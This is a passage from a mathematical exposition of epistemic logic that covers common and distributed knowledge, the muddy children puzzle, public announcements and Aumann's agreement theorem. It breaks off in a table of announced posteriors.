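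### Merging overlapping cells

In a finite model we can find the meet by hand:

1. List every cell of every agent.
2. If two sets on the list overlap, replace them with their union.
3. Repeat until no two sets overlap.

All the states in a merged set are reachable from one another. When the merging ends, any agent's cell that overlaps one of the remaining sets lies entirely inside it, so no state outside the set can be reached from inside it. The remaining sets are therefore the cells of the meet.

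For the tank, the list starts with agent 1's cells $\{1,2\},\{3,4\},\{5,6\}$ and agent 2's cells $\{1\},\{2,3\},\{4,5\},\{6\}$. The set $\{1,2\}$ overlaps $\{2,3\}$, their union overlaps $\{3,4\}$, and so on until all six states are in one set. The meet therefore has a single cell, which is not inside $e=\{1,2,3,4,5\}$, so the event that the tank is not full is not common knowledge at any state. Only facts that hold at all six states are common knowledge, such as that the tank contains at most 6 litres.

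Now add a line to agent 1's gauge between 5 and 6 litres. His cell $\{5,6\}$ splits into $\{5\}$ and $\{6\}$, while agent 2's partition stays the same. Merging now stops with two sets, so the meet is

$$\{1,2,3,4,5\},\quad \{6\}.$$

The first of these is $e$ itself, so $e$ is common knowledge at states 1 to 5.

At state 1, both agents' readings are unchanged. Agent 1's cell is still $\{1,2\}$ and agent 2's is still $\{1\}$. Yet $E^5(e)$ used to fail there, and now $E^k(e)$ holds for every $k$. The new line only split one of agent 1's cells at the other end of the tank, but the old route from 1 to 6 passed through that cell. We are still assuming that both agents know where the lines are on both gauges.

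In the three-card game, merging puts all six deals into one cell, so the players' common knowledge consists of the facts that hold at every deal, for example that if player 1 has $B$, then player 2 has $A$ or $C$.

With infinitely many states, merging may never finish. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, a message arrives either immediately or one second after it is sent. The sender knows when it was sent, and the receiver knows when it arrived. Suppose it was sent and arrived at time 0. The receiver considers it possible that it was sent at $-1$. If it had been, the sender would have considered it possible that it arrived at $-1$, in which case the receiver would have considered it possible that it was sent at $-2$. The same reasoning repeats without end, reaching ever earlier times. So it is not common knowledge that the message was sent after time $-1000$, even though the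 receiver knows the sending time to within a second.

### Common knowledge as the knowledge of "any fool"

By the theorem, $C(e)$ is the union of the cells of the meet that lie inside $e$. We calculated an agent's knowledge from a partition in the same way, so $C$ behaves like the knowledge operator of an extra agent whose partition is the meet. Fagin and colleagues credit the computer scientist John McCarthy with describing common knowledge as what "any fool" knows. Because $C$ comes from a partition, it has all the properties of knowledge that we proved for partitions, including both kinds of introspection. By negative introspection, if an event is not common knowledge, then that fact is itself common knowledge.

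An agent who knows something also knows that he knows it, but the same is not true of "everyone knows". When the tank holds 4 litres and agent 1 has his original gauge, everyone knows that the tank is not full, but not everyone knows that everyone knows this.

We can also define $E$ and $C$ for a smaller group using only its members' partitions. A larger group has more cells to merge, so adding members can destroy common knowledge but never create it.

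### The fixed-point axiom and the induction rule

Logicians, whose sentences are finite, treat $C$ as a separate symbol with its own rules. One of these is the *fixed-point axiom*,

$$C\varphi \;\Leftrightarrow\; E(\varphi\wedge C\varphi).$$

A fact is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge. To prove this for events, suppose that $C(e)$ holds at $s$. Then $e$ and $C(e)$ both hold throughout the cell of the meet at $s$, which contains every agent's cell at $s$, so everyone knows $e\cap C(e)$. Conversely, if everyone knows $e\cap C(e)$, then $C(e)$ is true, because nobody knows anything false.

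The name comes from treating the right-hand side as a function that takes an event $x$ to $E(e\cap x)$. By the axiom, this function maps $C(e)$ to itself, so $C(e)$ is a *fixed point* of the function. It need not be the only one. The empty event is always a fixed point, because nobody knows the impossible event. The fixed points are exactly the self-evident events inside $e$. If $x=E(e\cap x)$, then $x$ lies inside $e$ because knowledge is true, so $x=E(x)$. Conversely, if $x$ is self-evident and lies inside $e$, then $E(e\cap x)=E(x)=x$. By the theorem, $C(e)$ is the union of all these events, so it is the largest fixed point.

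The *induction rule* supplies this missing information:

$$\text{If } \varphi\Rightarrow E(\psi\wedge\varphi) \text{ is true at every state, then so is } \varphi\Rightarrow C\psi.$$

To see why, suppose $\varphi$ is true at $s$. By the assumption, $\psi$ and $\varphi$ are both true at every state one step from $s$. Since $\varphi$ is true at those states, the assumption applies again, so $\psi$ and $\varphi$ are true at every state two steps away, and so on along any route. In the tank with the extra line, let both $\varphi$ and $\psi$ be "the tank is not full". Everyone knows this whenever it is true, so by the rule it is common knowledge whenever it is true.

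The assumption has to hold at every state. With agent 1's original gauge, $e\Rightarrow E(e)$ is true at state 1, since everyone there knows that the tank is not full. But it is false at state 5, and $e$ is not common knowledge at state 1. Lismont and Mongin discuss an alternative axiom that requires the implication itself to be common knowledge:

$$C(\varphi\Rightarrow E\varphi)\;\Rightarrow\;(E\varphi\Rightarrow C\varphi).$$

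With suitable supporting rules, this axiom and the induction rule lead to the same theorems.

Some rule like induction is necessary. The fixed-point axiom lets us prove $C\varphi\Rightarrow E^k\varphi$ for each $k$, but no finite proof can derive $C\varphi$ from the sentences $E\varphi, E^2\varphi,\dots$, because it uses only finitely many of them, and a long enough tank makes those true at some state where $C\varphi$ is false. When we add the fixed-point axiom, the induction rule and the definition of $E$ to the S5 axioms for each agent, we can prove every valid sentence about individual and common knowledge.

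The philosopher Jon Barwise distinguished the "iterate" view of common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, from the "fixed-point" view, in which common knowledge is defined in terms of itself. The two views agree in partition models, but they can differ if an agent knows each of infinitely many events without knowing their intersection. For example, an agent might be able to measure a number to any finite precision without knowing its exact value.

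The tank with no upper limit, where $E^k(e)$ is the event that it holds more than $k$ litres, becomes an example if we add a state $\infty$. Agent 2 can recognise this state. Agent 1 can establish there that the level is above any given number, but not that it is infinite, so at $\infty$ he knows exactly the events that contain $\infty$ and every number from some point on. For each $k$, $E^k(e)$ now contains $\infty$ and all the numbers above $k$, so at $\infty$ the event $e$ is mutual knowledge of every order. But the intersection of all the $E^k(e)$ is $\{\infty\}$, which agent 1 does not know. He therefore does not know that $e$ is mutual knowledge of every order, and the fixed-point axiom fails for the infinite intersection.

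Lismont and Mongin studied more general models that allow such agents, and found that in these models the infinite list is weaker than the fixed-point axiom. They fix this in two equivalent ways, either by continuing the list beyond its infinitely many finite stages or by defining common knowledge directly by self-evident events, which they call "belief closed". The second is much simpler. In the example, the only self-evident event inside $e$ is the empty one, so $e$ is not common knowledge at $\infty$ by this definition.

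### Opposite uses of "meet" and "join"

Some authors use "join" for what we call the meet. Both words come from the theory of ordered sets, in which the meet of two things is the largest thing below both and the join is the smallest thing above both. Their meaning therefore depends on which partitions count as higher. Aumann puts finer partitions higher because they carry more information, as do Fagin and colleagues. Many mathematicians put coarser partitions higher because they have larger cells, which swaps the two words.

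Papers can also differ in which objects they order. *Semantic Structures for Spatially-Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (Valencia, 2019) obtains distributed knowledge as a meet of knowledge operators, whereas we will define it by a join. In Valencia's ordering, an operator is lower if it yields more knowledge. When reading a new paper, it is safest to check whether the operation makes cells larger or smaller, because common knowledge always corresponds to larger cells and distributed knowledge to smaller ones.

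### Pooling what the group knows

Fagin and colleagues introduce *distributed knowledge* with an example in which Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, while Charlie knows only that Bob does not love Carol. Neither knows whom Bob loves, but they could work it out by combining what they know.

The *join* of the agents' partitions is the coarsest partition that is finer than all of them. Its cell at $s$ is the intersection of the agents' cells,

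$$J(s)=I_1(s)\cap\dots\cap I_n(s).$$

These intersections form a partition, since sharing a cell with $s$ for every agent at once is an equivalence relation. They are as large as possible, because any cell that lies inside each $I_i(s)$ also lies inside their intersection. The event that the group has distributed knowledge of $e$ is

$$D(e)=\{s : J(s)\subseteq e\}.$$

Pooling the members' information rules out any state that at least one member can rule out. When the tank holds 3 litres, agent 1's cell is $\{3,4\}$ and agent 2's is $\{2,3\}$, so they have distributed knowledge that it holds exactly 3 litres. With the original gauges, every cell of the join contains a single state, so everything true about the tank is distributed knowledge. Calculating the join takes one pass through the states, but finding the meet can take many mergers because each one may create new overlaps.

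Fagin and colleagues contrast the fool with a "wise man", who knows what every member of the group knows. His partition is the join, so his knowledge also has all the S5 properties. For each agent $i$,

$$C(e)\subseteq E(e)\subseteq K_i(e)\subseteq D(e)\subseteq e.$$

Galimullin and Kuijer (2025) emphasise in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* that distributed knowledge concerns what was true before anyone spoke. In the weather example, the join has a cell containing only the state where it is sunny but the friend's message to agent 1 was lost. In that state, the agents have distributed knowledge that it is sunny and agent 1 does not know it. If agent 2 now tells him, that statement becomes false. By pooling their information, the agents learn that he did not know it before.

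### Two models that differ only in distributed knowledge

Suppose a coin lies under a cup and $p$ means that it shows heads. Model 1 has two states, $s$ for heads and $t$ for tails. Neither agent has any information about the coin, so each agent's partition has the single cell $\{s,t\}$.

In Model 2, someone who has seen the coin gives each agent a slip of paper with the digit 1 or 2. The two digits match if the coin shows heads and differ if it shows tails, and each agent sees only their own slip. There are now two heads states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two tails states, $t_1$ and $t_2$, where the subscript is the digit on agent 1's slip.

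| State | Coin | Agent 1's slip | Agent 2's slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | heads | 1 | 1 |
| $s_2$ | heads | 2 | 2 |
| $t_1$ | tails | 1 | 2 |
| $t_2$ | tails | 2 | 1 |

Sorting the states by slip gives the partitions:

$$\text{Agent 1:}\quad \{s_1,t_1\},\ \{s_2,t_2\}\qquad\qquad \text{Agent 2:}\quad \{s_1,t_2\},\ \{s_2,t_1\}.$$

Neither agent can tell from their own slip whether the coin shows heads or tails, because each of their cells contains one heads state and one tails state. They learn this if they compare slips. At $s_1$ the join's cell is $\{s_1,t_1\}\cap\{s_1,t_2\}=\{s_1\}$, and $p$ is true at $s_1$, so $Dp$ is true. At $s$ in Model 1 the join's cell is $\{s,t\}$, so $Dp$ is false.

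If $p$ is the only basic sentence, no sentence about individual or common knowledge can distinguish $s$ from $s_1$. We can prove this with a bisimulation, which links states that agree on the basic sentences. If two states are linked, any state that an agent cannot distinguish from either one must be linked to a state that the agent cannot distinguish from the other.

We link $s$ to $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $t$ to $t_1$ and $t_2$. Linked states agree on $p$. In both models every cell of every agent contains a heads state and a tails state, so the second condition also holds. Linked states therefore agree on every sentence built with $K_1$ and $K_2$. They also agree on sentences with $C$, because we can match any route in one model step by step in the other, ending at a linked state. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove this in general and use a similar pair of models to show that linked states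 can disagree on sentences with $D$.

It fails because the second condition applies to one agent at a time, whereas distributed knowledge depends on which states *all* the members confuse at once. In Model 1, both agents confuse $s$ with the same state $t$. In Model 2, agent 1 confuses $s_1$ with $t_1$ and agent 2 confuses $s_1$ with $t_2$, so each agent has a suitable tails state, but no single tails state works for both.

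A *collective bisimulation* therefore imposes the second condition on groups as well. If two states are linked and every member of a group confuses one of them with $t$, then there must be a single state linked to $t$ that every member confuses with the other. The links between our two models do not satisfy this. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove, for a slightly stricter version, that linked states agree on distributed knowledge too. *Communication Pattern Logic* (2022) adapts the idea to simplicial models. Using a version that ignores a chosen basic sentence, *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics* (2026) proves that any S5 sentence about individual and distributed knowledge has a strongest consequence that does not mention the chosen sentence.

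### Does the information have to be put into words?

Another question in both models is how agents pool their information. Under the *full communication* definition, a group has distributed knowledge of a sentence only if that sentence follows logically from the sentences its members know. To avoid circularity, the sentences the members know must not contain the distributed knowledge operator $D$.

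By this definition, $p$ is not distributed knowledge at $s_1$. We have just seen that $s_1$ and $s_2$ agree on every sentence without $D$, as do $t_1$ and $t_2$. Each agent considers one heads state and one tails state possible, so the two agents know the same sentences. All of these are true at $t_1$, where $p$ is false, so $p$ does not follow from them. Roelofsen (2005), in *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics*, credits van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, and also Gerbrandy, with noticing this mismatch, and characterises exactly the models in which it does not arise. In a draft from the same year, *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited*, Roelofsen notes that the standard definition also fits badly with bisimulation, as our two models show, and that this can be used as an argument against the definition.

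But the agents could learn which side the coin shows by reading their slips to each other. They cannot do this in our language only because it has no sentences about slips. If we add "agent 1's slip shows 1" and "agent 2's slip shows 1", then at $s_1$ each agent knows the sentence about their own slip, and both know that the coin shows heads exactly when the slips match. Together, what they know implies $p$.

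The same reasoning works whenever each member's cell is definable by a sentence. Let $\chi_1$ and $\chi_2$ define the cells of two agents at some state, and suppose $\varphi$ is true throughout their intersection. Then $\chi_1\wedge\chi_2\Rightarrow\varphi$ is true at every state of the model, so both agents know it. Agent 1 also knows $\chi_1$, agent 2 knows $\chi_2$, and $\varphi$ follows from these three sentences. In a finite model where no two states agree on every sentence, the two definitions therefore coincide for sentences without $D$. Full communication never gives the group more than the join does, because anything a member knows is true throughout the intersection of the cells.

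Galimullin and Kuijer do not take sides, and add more possibilities. Agents might share one sentence each or infinitely many, speak at once or in turn, and succeed if one of them learns the fact or only if all do. Combining such choices gives twelve definitions, some of which are equivalent. If each agent shares a single sentence, speaking at once is equivalent to speaking in turn. For a partition model, the join seems the natural choice, since the model describes the agents' information without specifying which sentences they could use to express it.

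### Groups with infinitely many members

Economists sometimes model a market as having infinitely many traders, and a computer network may have no fixed limit on its size. The definitions of $E$, $C$ and $D$ and the theorem about common knowledge apply unchanged to infinite groups. The proof of the theorem does not depend on the group being finite, and each route still has only finitely many steps.

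The logic needs some changes when there are infinitely many agents, because $E\varphi$ can no longer be defined as the finite conjunction $K_1\varphi\wedge\dots\wedge K_n\varphi$. *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents* (Halpern and Shore, 2018) replaces this definition with several axioms. For example, if everyone in a group $G$ knows $\varphi$, then so does each member. Conversely, if finitely many groups or individuals together include everyone in $G$, and all of them know $\varphi$, then everyone in $G$ knows $\varphi$.

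If the only group the language can mention is the infinite group of all agents, the last axiom adds nothing. The axioms then permit a nonstandard reading of $E$ in which every agent knows $\varphi$ but "everyone knows $\varphi$" is false. Halpern and Shore prove that their axioms are still complete, with the fixed-point axiom and the induction rule unchanged. This holds because a finite sentence can name only finitely many agents.

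An infinite group can have distributed knowledge that none of its finite subgroups has. Suppose the states are $0,1,2,\dots$, and for each $n\ge 1$ there is an agent who can tell only whether the state is $n$. If the state is 0, the group can rule out every other number, so it has distributed knowledge that the state is 0. A finite subgroup can rule out only finitely many of them. Valencia uses the term *group compactness* for the case where some finite subgroup already has the group's distributed knowledge, and gives conditions that guarantee it.

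## Muddy children: how a public announcement changes the model

Each model so far describes what agents know at one moment. When someone speaks in front of the whole group, the agents learn something and the model must change. The standard example is the muddy children puzzle, which Halpern and Moses took from a 1981 paper by Jon Barwise.

Some children have been playing outside, and $k$ of them now have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the other foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if they are muddy, and the children all answer at the same time. The first $k-1$ times they all say "No", and the $k$th time the muddy children say "Yes".

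If two or more children are muddy, every child can already see that the father's statement is true. But if he doesn't make it, they never find out who is muddy.

*History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) describes an older relative of the puzzle, a parlour game mentioned in a footnote to an 1823 edition of Rabelais. Players whose faces have been secretly blackened laugh at one another, each thinking that the joke is on someone else. Maurice Kraitchik's 1942 puzzle book has three philosophers with painted faces, one of whom works out why the other two are laughing. In these older versions only one person draws a conclusion, whereas the repeated question in the muddy children puzzle lets every child reason from what the others do.

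The solution assumes that all the children can see and hear, that they and their father are truthful, and that the children reason perfectly. The children must also know these facts, know that the others know them, and so on for several levels. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, three children, Alice, Bob and Charlie, are muddy. If Alice considers it possible that Bob considers it possible that Charlie didn't hear the father, she can't say "Yes" to the third question, even if Charlie did hear him. The usual model treats all these assumptions as common knowledge.

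### The cube

With three children there are eight states. We write 101 for the state $(1,0,1)$, in which children 1 and 3 are muddy and child 2 is clean. Each child confuses the two states that differ only in that child's own forehead, which gives these cells:

| Child | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\{000,100\},\ \{010,110\},\ \{001,101\},\ \{011,111\}$ |
| 2 | $\{000,010\},\ \{100,110\},\ \{001,011\},\ \{101,111\}$ |
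| 3 | $\{000,001\},\ \{100,101\},\ \{010,011\},\ \{110,111\}$ |

If we read the digits as coordinates, the states are the corners of a cube and the cells are its twelve edges. Child 1's four edges run in one direction, child 2's in another and child 3's in the third. With $n$ children, the states are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube.

The cells already depend on the assumption that everyone can see. If it were common knowledge that child 1 was blind, she would have a single cell containing all eight states.

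Let the true state be 101, and let $m$ be the event that at least one child is muddy, which holds everywhere except at 000. A child fails to know $m$ only in a cell that contains 000, so

$$E(m)=\{110,101,011,111\},\qquad E^2(m)=\{111\},\qquad E^3(m)=\varnothing.$$

At 101 everyone knows that at least one child is muddy, but not everyone knows that everyone knows it. Child 1 considers 001 possible, and at 001 child 3 would see two clean faces and consider 000 possible.

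The general rule follows from the lemma about counting steps. Each step along an edge changes one child's forehead. If $k$ children are muddy, at least one is still muddy after $k-1$ steps, but $k$ steps can lead to the state where everyone is clean. So $E^{k-1}(m)$ holds and $E^k(m)$ fails. (For $k=1$, $E^0(m)$ is just $m$.)

### From the father's statement to the answers

The father's statement removes 000. Child 1's cell at 100, child 2's at 010 and child 3's at 001 each shrink to a single state. If only one child is muddy, that child now knows it.

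At 101 nobody is in that position, so all three children answer "No" to the first question. At 100, 010 or 001 the muddy child would have answered "Yes", so the three "No" answers eliminate these states too, leaving 110, 101, 011 and 111.

Child 1's cell at 101 used to contain 001, and child 3's used to contain 100. Both states are gone, so children 1 and 3 know that they are muddy and answer "Yes" to the second question. Child 2 still can't tell 101 from 111 and answers "No". The children would give these answers only at 101, so child 2 learns that she is clean.

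| Moment | States left | Child 1's cell at 101 | Child 2's cell at 101 | Child 3's cell at 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | all eight | $\{001,101\}$ | $\{101,111\}$ | $\{100,101\}$ |
| After his statement | all but 000 | $\{001,101\}$ | $\{101,111\}$ | $\{100,101\}$ |
| After the first answers | 110, 101, 011, 111 | $\{101\}$ | $\{101,111\}$ | $\{101\}$ |
| After the second answers | 101 | $\{101\}$ | $\{101\}$ | $\{101\}$ |

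The first two rows have the same cells. The father's statement tells no child anything new about who is muddy, and it changes cells only at states other than the true one. At 001, which child 1 considers possible, child 3 would have been unsure about his own forehead before the statement but would be sure after it. Child 3's "No" therefore rules out 001 for child 1, which it could not have done before the statement.

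The same pattern holds for any number of children. After the father's statement and $k-1$ rounds of "No", only states with at least $k$ muddy children remain. If exactly $k$ are muddy, each of them sees $k-1$ muddy faces and answers "Yes" in round $k$. The clean children see $k$ muddy faces and learn that they are clean only from that answer. If the father asks whether they know *whether* they are muddy, they can say "Yes" in round $k+1$. As van Ditmarsch points out, many versions of the puzzle ask instead whether the children know *that* they are muddy, and then the clean children never say "Yes".

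### If the father says nothing, or says too much

Suppose the father asks his question without first making his statement. In the full cube, each cell of a child's partition contains one state where that child is muddy and one where the child is clean. All the children therefore answer "No" at every state, so their answers rule out no states. The cube is unchanged when he asks again, and by induction it stays unchanged however often he asks. This is true even with fifty children, all muddy, when $E^{49}(m)$ already holds.

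A more informative statement can also be less useful. Fagin and colleagues ask what happens if the father says that child 1 is muddy. The remaining states are 100, 110, 101 and 111. In all four, child 1 knows that she is muddy, and children 2 and 3 don't know whether they are. The answers are therefore always "Yes", "No", "No", so they rule out no states. If the true state is 101, child 3 never finds out that he is muddy, although he would have found out in the second round if the father had said only that at least one child was muddy.

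The statement must also be public. If two or more children are muddy and the father takes each child aside without the others noticing, he tells them only what they already know. Fagin and colleagues then imagine that each child has secretly hidden a microphone on each of the others, so that every child knows that the others have heard. If only children 1 and 3 are muddy, this is enough, because child 1 knows that child 3 has heard the father, so child 3's "No" shows her that she is muddy. If child 2 is muddy too, it is not enough, because child 1 doesn't know about child 2's microphone and so doesn't know that child 2 knows that child 3 has heard.

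### Public announcements in general

The father's statement and the children's answers all change the model in the same way. To announce an event $e$ publicly and truthfully, we keep only the states in $e$ and replace each cell $I_i(s)$ by

$$I_i(s)\cap e.$$

The valuation stays the same at the remaining states, since the announcement doesn't change which children are muddy. The new cells still partition these states, because removing states from cells that don't overlap can't make them overlap.

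Jan Plaza published the first logic of such announcements in 1989, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld independently developed a similar one.

For any set of states $f$, an agent knows $f$ after the announcement exactly when $I_i(s)\cap e\subseteq f$. This is equivalent to $I_i(s)\subseteq \neg e\cup f$, which means that she already knew "if $e$, then $f$". Before the first answers, child 1 could see exactly one muddy face, so she knew that if at least two children were muddy, she was one of them. When all the children answered "No", she learned that at least two were muddy and could conclude that she was muddy herself.

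Logicians write $[\varphi!]\psi$ for "if $\varphi$ is true, then $\psi$ is true after its announcement". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives rules for rewriting any such sentence about individual knowledge as an announcement-free sentence about the original model. For example, $[\varphi!]K_i\psi$ becomes $\varphi\Rightarrow K_i[\varphi!]\psi$, which moves the announcement inside $K_i$. Some sentences about common knowledge can't be rewritten this way. Whether $q$ will be common knowledge after someone announces $p$ depends on routes that pass only through states where $p$ is true, and $C$ alone can't pick out those routes.

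Fagin and colleagues note that, strictly, the announcement removes only the links between 000 and the other states, while 000 itself stays in the model. On this reading, an announcement splits every cell into the part inside $e$ and the part outside it. No links then connect states inside $e$ to states outside it, so deleting the outside states doesn't change which statements are true at the states that remain.

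Truthfulness matters because a false announcement removes the true state. In one of van Ditmarsch's variants, Anne is the only muddy child of three but wrongly fails to step forward in the first round. Bill and Cath, who are both clean, each conclude that there must be a second muddy child and step forward in the next round.

What the children learn also depends on what they observe. In each round they might hear only whether anybody knows, or they might see who knows. Both give the same result in the ordinary puzzle, but van Ditmarsch (2025), in *Muddy Waters*, shows that they can give different ones. Suppose the father has said enough to leave only the states 000, 100 and 110. Child 3 then knows in every state whether she is muddy, so the others learn nothing from hearing that somebody knows. But children 2 and 3 would step forward at 000, only child 3 at 100, and children 1 and 3 at 110,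 so anyone who sees which children move learns the state.

### Announcements that make themselves false

After the children announce in the first round that none of them knows whether they are muddy, it is common knowledge that none of them knew. The announcement is no longer true, though, because it has let children 1 and 3 find out.

In the clearest case this always happens. Suppose someone tells agent 1 "it is raining, and you don't know it", or in symbols

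$$p\wedge\neg K_1p.$$

Logicians call $p \land \neg K_1p$ a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Its event is the set of $p$ states at which agent 1 doesn't know $p$. The announcement leaves only $p$ states, so all of agent 1's cells now lie inside the event that $p$ is true. He therefore knows $p$ at every remaining state, which makes $\neg K_1p$ false, and with it the whole sentence. This is why, in the San Francisco example, "it is sunny and agent 1 doesn't know it" became false once agent 2 told him.

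After a public announcement, only the states in $e$ remain, so it is common knowledge that the sentence was true when it was announced. The sentence itself may not become common knowledge, because it may be false in some of the remaining states when it is evaluated again in the new model, where the cells are smaller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2006 result by van Ditmarsch and Barteld Kooi that identifies many sentences that always stay true after they are announced. They include all those built from basic sentences and their negations with "and", "or", "knows" and "it is common knowledge that". These sentences never deny that anyone knows something, so removing states can't make them false.

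### A child who may not have heard

An exercise by Fagin and colleagues drops the assumption that everyone heard the father. It is common knowledge that every child is listening except possibly child 1. From earlier games, the children know that the father will say either that at least one of them is muddy or something uninformative, such as that the field is muddy. If he could only say the first, child 1 would know what he said without listening.

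With two children, the four states of the ordinary puzzle are no longer enough. Suppose child 1 is muddy, child 2 is clean, and the father says that at least one child is muddy. If child 1 heard him, she knows that she is muddy, and if she didn't, she doesn't know. A state determines what every agent knows, so these must be two different states, even though the same child is muddy in both. Child 2 has to consider both possible. A public announcement can't produce such a model, because it only removes states.

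We therefore add two letters to each state. The first is $m$ if the father said that at least one child is muddy, and $r$ if he made the empty remark. The second is $h$ if child 1 heard him and $d$ if she was distracted. The father is truthful, so $00mh$ and $00md$ are impossible, which leaves fourteen of the sixteen combinations. Child 2 always knows what the father said but not whether child 1 heard it. Child 1 knows whether she heard, and knows what he said only if she did.

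Let the true state be $11mh$, so that both children are muddy and both heard. Their cells are

$$\text{Child 1:}\ \{01mh,11mh\}\qquad\qquad \text{Child 2:}\ \{10mh,10md,11mh,11md\}.$$

Both children answer "No" to the first question. This rules out $01mh$, where child 2 would have said "Yes", and $10mh$, where child 1 would have. Child 1 now knows that she is muddy and says "Yes" to the second question. Child 2 still says "No", because he considers $10md$ possible, where child 1 said "No" to the first question only because she wasn't listening to the announcement. Her "Yes" rules out $10md$, so he says "Yes" to the third question, one round later than in the ordinary puzzle. If child 1 was distracted, the true state is $11md$ and neither child ever says "Yes".

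In another variant that van Ditmarsch describes, more widespread doubt keeps anyone from ever stepping forward. The father promises to give each of three children an envelope with the information, without saying when. Anne and Bill are muddy, and every envelope arrives before the first question. But Anne can't rule out that Bill's "No" only means that his envelope hasn't come, and Bill has the same doubt about her.

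Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki found a general way to build these larger models in 1998. They use a second structure to describe what may have happened. Its points are possible *events*, in the everyday sense of the word, and each agent has an indistinguishability relation on these too. Each event has a precondition, a sentence that must be true for the event to happen. The new model contains a copy of each old state for every event that could have happened there. An agent cannot distinguish two copies if she can distinguish neither the old states nor the events.

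The exercise has four events, $mh$, $md$, $rh$ and $rd$. Events $mh$ and $md$ can each happen at three of the four mud states, and $rh$ and $rd$ can each happen at all four, which gives $3+3+4+4=14$ copies of states. A public announcement is the special case with one event, where each state has at most one copy.

If the agents' relations on the events are equivalence relations, the new model again has a partition for each agent. A fully private message, one that the other agents don't suspect, doesn't meet this condition. Those agents would go on believing that nothing had happened, and so would rule out the true state. Agents in a partition model can't do this, because the true state is always in every agent's cell.

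## Agreement and coordination: where common knowledge makes a difference

The muddy children could solve their puzzle with common knowledge but not with mutual knowledge alone. The difference also matters when two people disagree about a probability or need to act together.

### Priors and posteriors

A partition records which states an agent considers possible but not how likely each one is. We therefore add a *prior*, a probability distribution $P$ over the states that gives an agent's probabilities before she receives any private information. If all the agents have the same prior, it is a *common prior*. At state $s$, agent $i$ learns only that the true state is in the cell $I_i(s)$, so her *posterior* probability for an event $A$ is

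$$P(A\mid I_i(s))=\frac{P(A\cap I_i(s))}{P(I_i(s))}.$$

An agent's posterior is defined only if the agent's cell has positive probability. The posterior is the same at every state in the cell, so agents always know their own posteriors.

Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states and the cells

$$\text{Agent 1:}\quad \{1,2\},\ \{3,4\}\qquad\qquad \text{Agent 2:}\quad \{1,2,3\},\ \{4\}.$$

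Let $A=\{1,4\}$. Each of agent 1's cells contains one state in $A$ and one outside it, so his posterior is $1/2$ at every state. Agent 2's posterior is $1/3$ at states 1, 2 and 3, and 1 at state 4.

If the true state is 1, agent 1's posterior is $1/2$ and agent 2's is $1/3$. Agent 1 knows agent 2's posterior because it is $1/3$ at both states he considers possible. Agent 2 knows agent 1's posterior because it is the same at every state. Their disagreement is therefore mutual knowledge, but it is not common knowledge. Agent 2 considers state 3 possible, and at state 3 agent 1 would consider state 4 possible, where her posterior is 1. So she does not know that he knows her posterior.

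### The agreement theorem

**Theorem (Aumann, 1976).** Suppose two agents have a common prior that gives every cell positive probability. If it is common knowledge at some state that agent 1's posterior for an event $A$ is $q_1$ and agent 2's is $q_2$, then $q_1=q_2$.

The proof looks at one cell of the meet and calculates the probability of $A$ there in two ways.

1. Let $D$ be the event that the posteriors are $q_1$ and $q_2$. Since $D$ is common knowledge at $s$, it contains $M$, the cell of the meet in which $s$ lies.
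2. The meet is coarser than agent 1's partition, so his cells divide $M$ into sets $H_1,H_2,\dots$ that do not overlap.
3. Each $H_k$ lies inside $D$, so agent 1's posterior there is $q_1$. This means that $P(A\cap H_k)=q_1P(H_k)$.
4. Adding these equations over all the cells in $M$ gives $P(A\cap M)=q_1P(M)$, so $q_1=P(A\mid M)$.
5. Agent 2's cells also divide $M$, and the same argument gives $q_2=P(A\mid M)$. Therefore $q_1=q_2$.

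$P(A\mid M)$ is the posterior of McCarthy's "any fool", who knows only what is common knowledge. The average of an agent's posterior over the cells in $M$, weighted by probability, equals the fool's posterior. An agent's posterior that is the same in every cell must therefore equal the fool's. In the example, $M$ contains all four states and the fool's posterior is $1/2$. Agent 2's posterior also averages $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac14\cdot 1=\tfrac12$, but it varies within $M$, so it cannot be common knowledge.

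The common prior is essential. If nobody has seen the coin under the cup, and one agent's prior for heads is $1/2$ while the other's is $1/3$, it can be common knowledge that they disagree. The proof only uses the prior within $M$, though, so the agents' priors can differ outside it.

The agreement theorem also needs an assumption of positive probability. Suppose both agents have the cells $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$, and the common prior gives state 3 probability 1. The formula for the posterior is undefined at states 1 and 2, so agent 1 can be certain there that the state is 1 while agent 2 is certain that it is 2. Their disagreement is then common knowledge. We could delete such states from a finite model, but an agent who reads an exact real number from a gauge may have uncountably many cells, most of them with probability zero. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Common Knowledge with Probability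 1*, handle such models by defining knowledge as posterior probability 1. They require an agent who learns that the state is in some cell to give that cell probability 1, even if its prior probability was zero.

Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, replace the common prior with a condition they call local consistency. In a partition model, this condition requires two agents to have the same probabilities conditional on the cell of the meet that contains the true state. The agents in the last example violate it at states 1 and 2. Yang and Brandenburger also replace knowledge with certainty and, like Samet in 1990, do not use partitions.

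### Announcing posteriors until they agree

Suppose the agents in the four-state example take turns announcing their posteriors, and the true state is 1. Each announcement is public, so it removes every state at which the speaker would have announced a different number.

| Turn | Speaker | Announcement | States removed | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | $1/2$ | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
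| 2 | Agent 2 | $1/3$ | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | Agent 1 | $1/2$ | 3 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Agent 2 | $1/2$ | none | 1, 2 |

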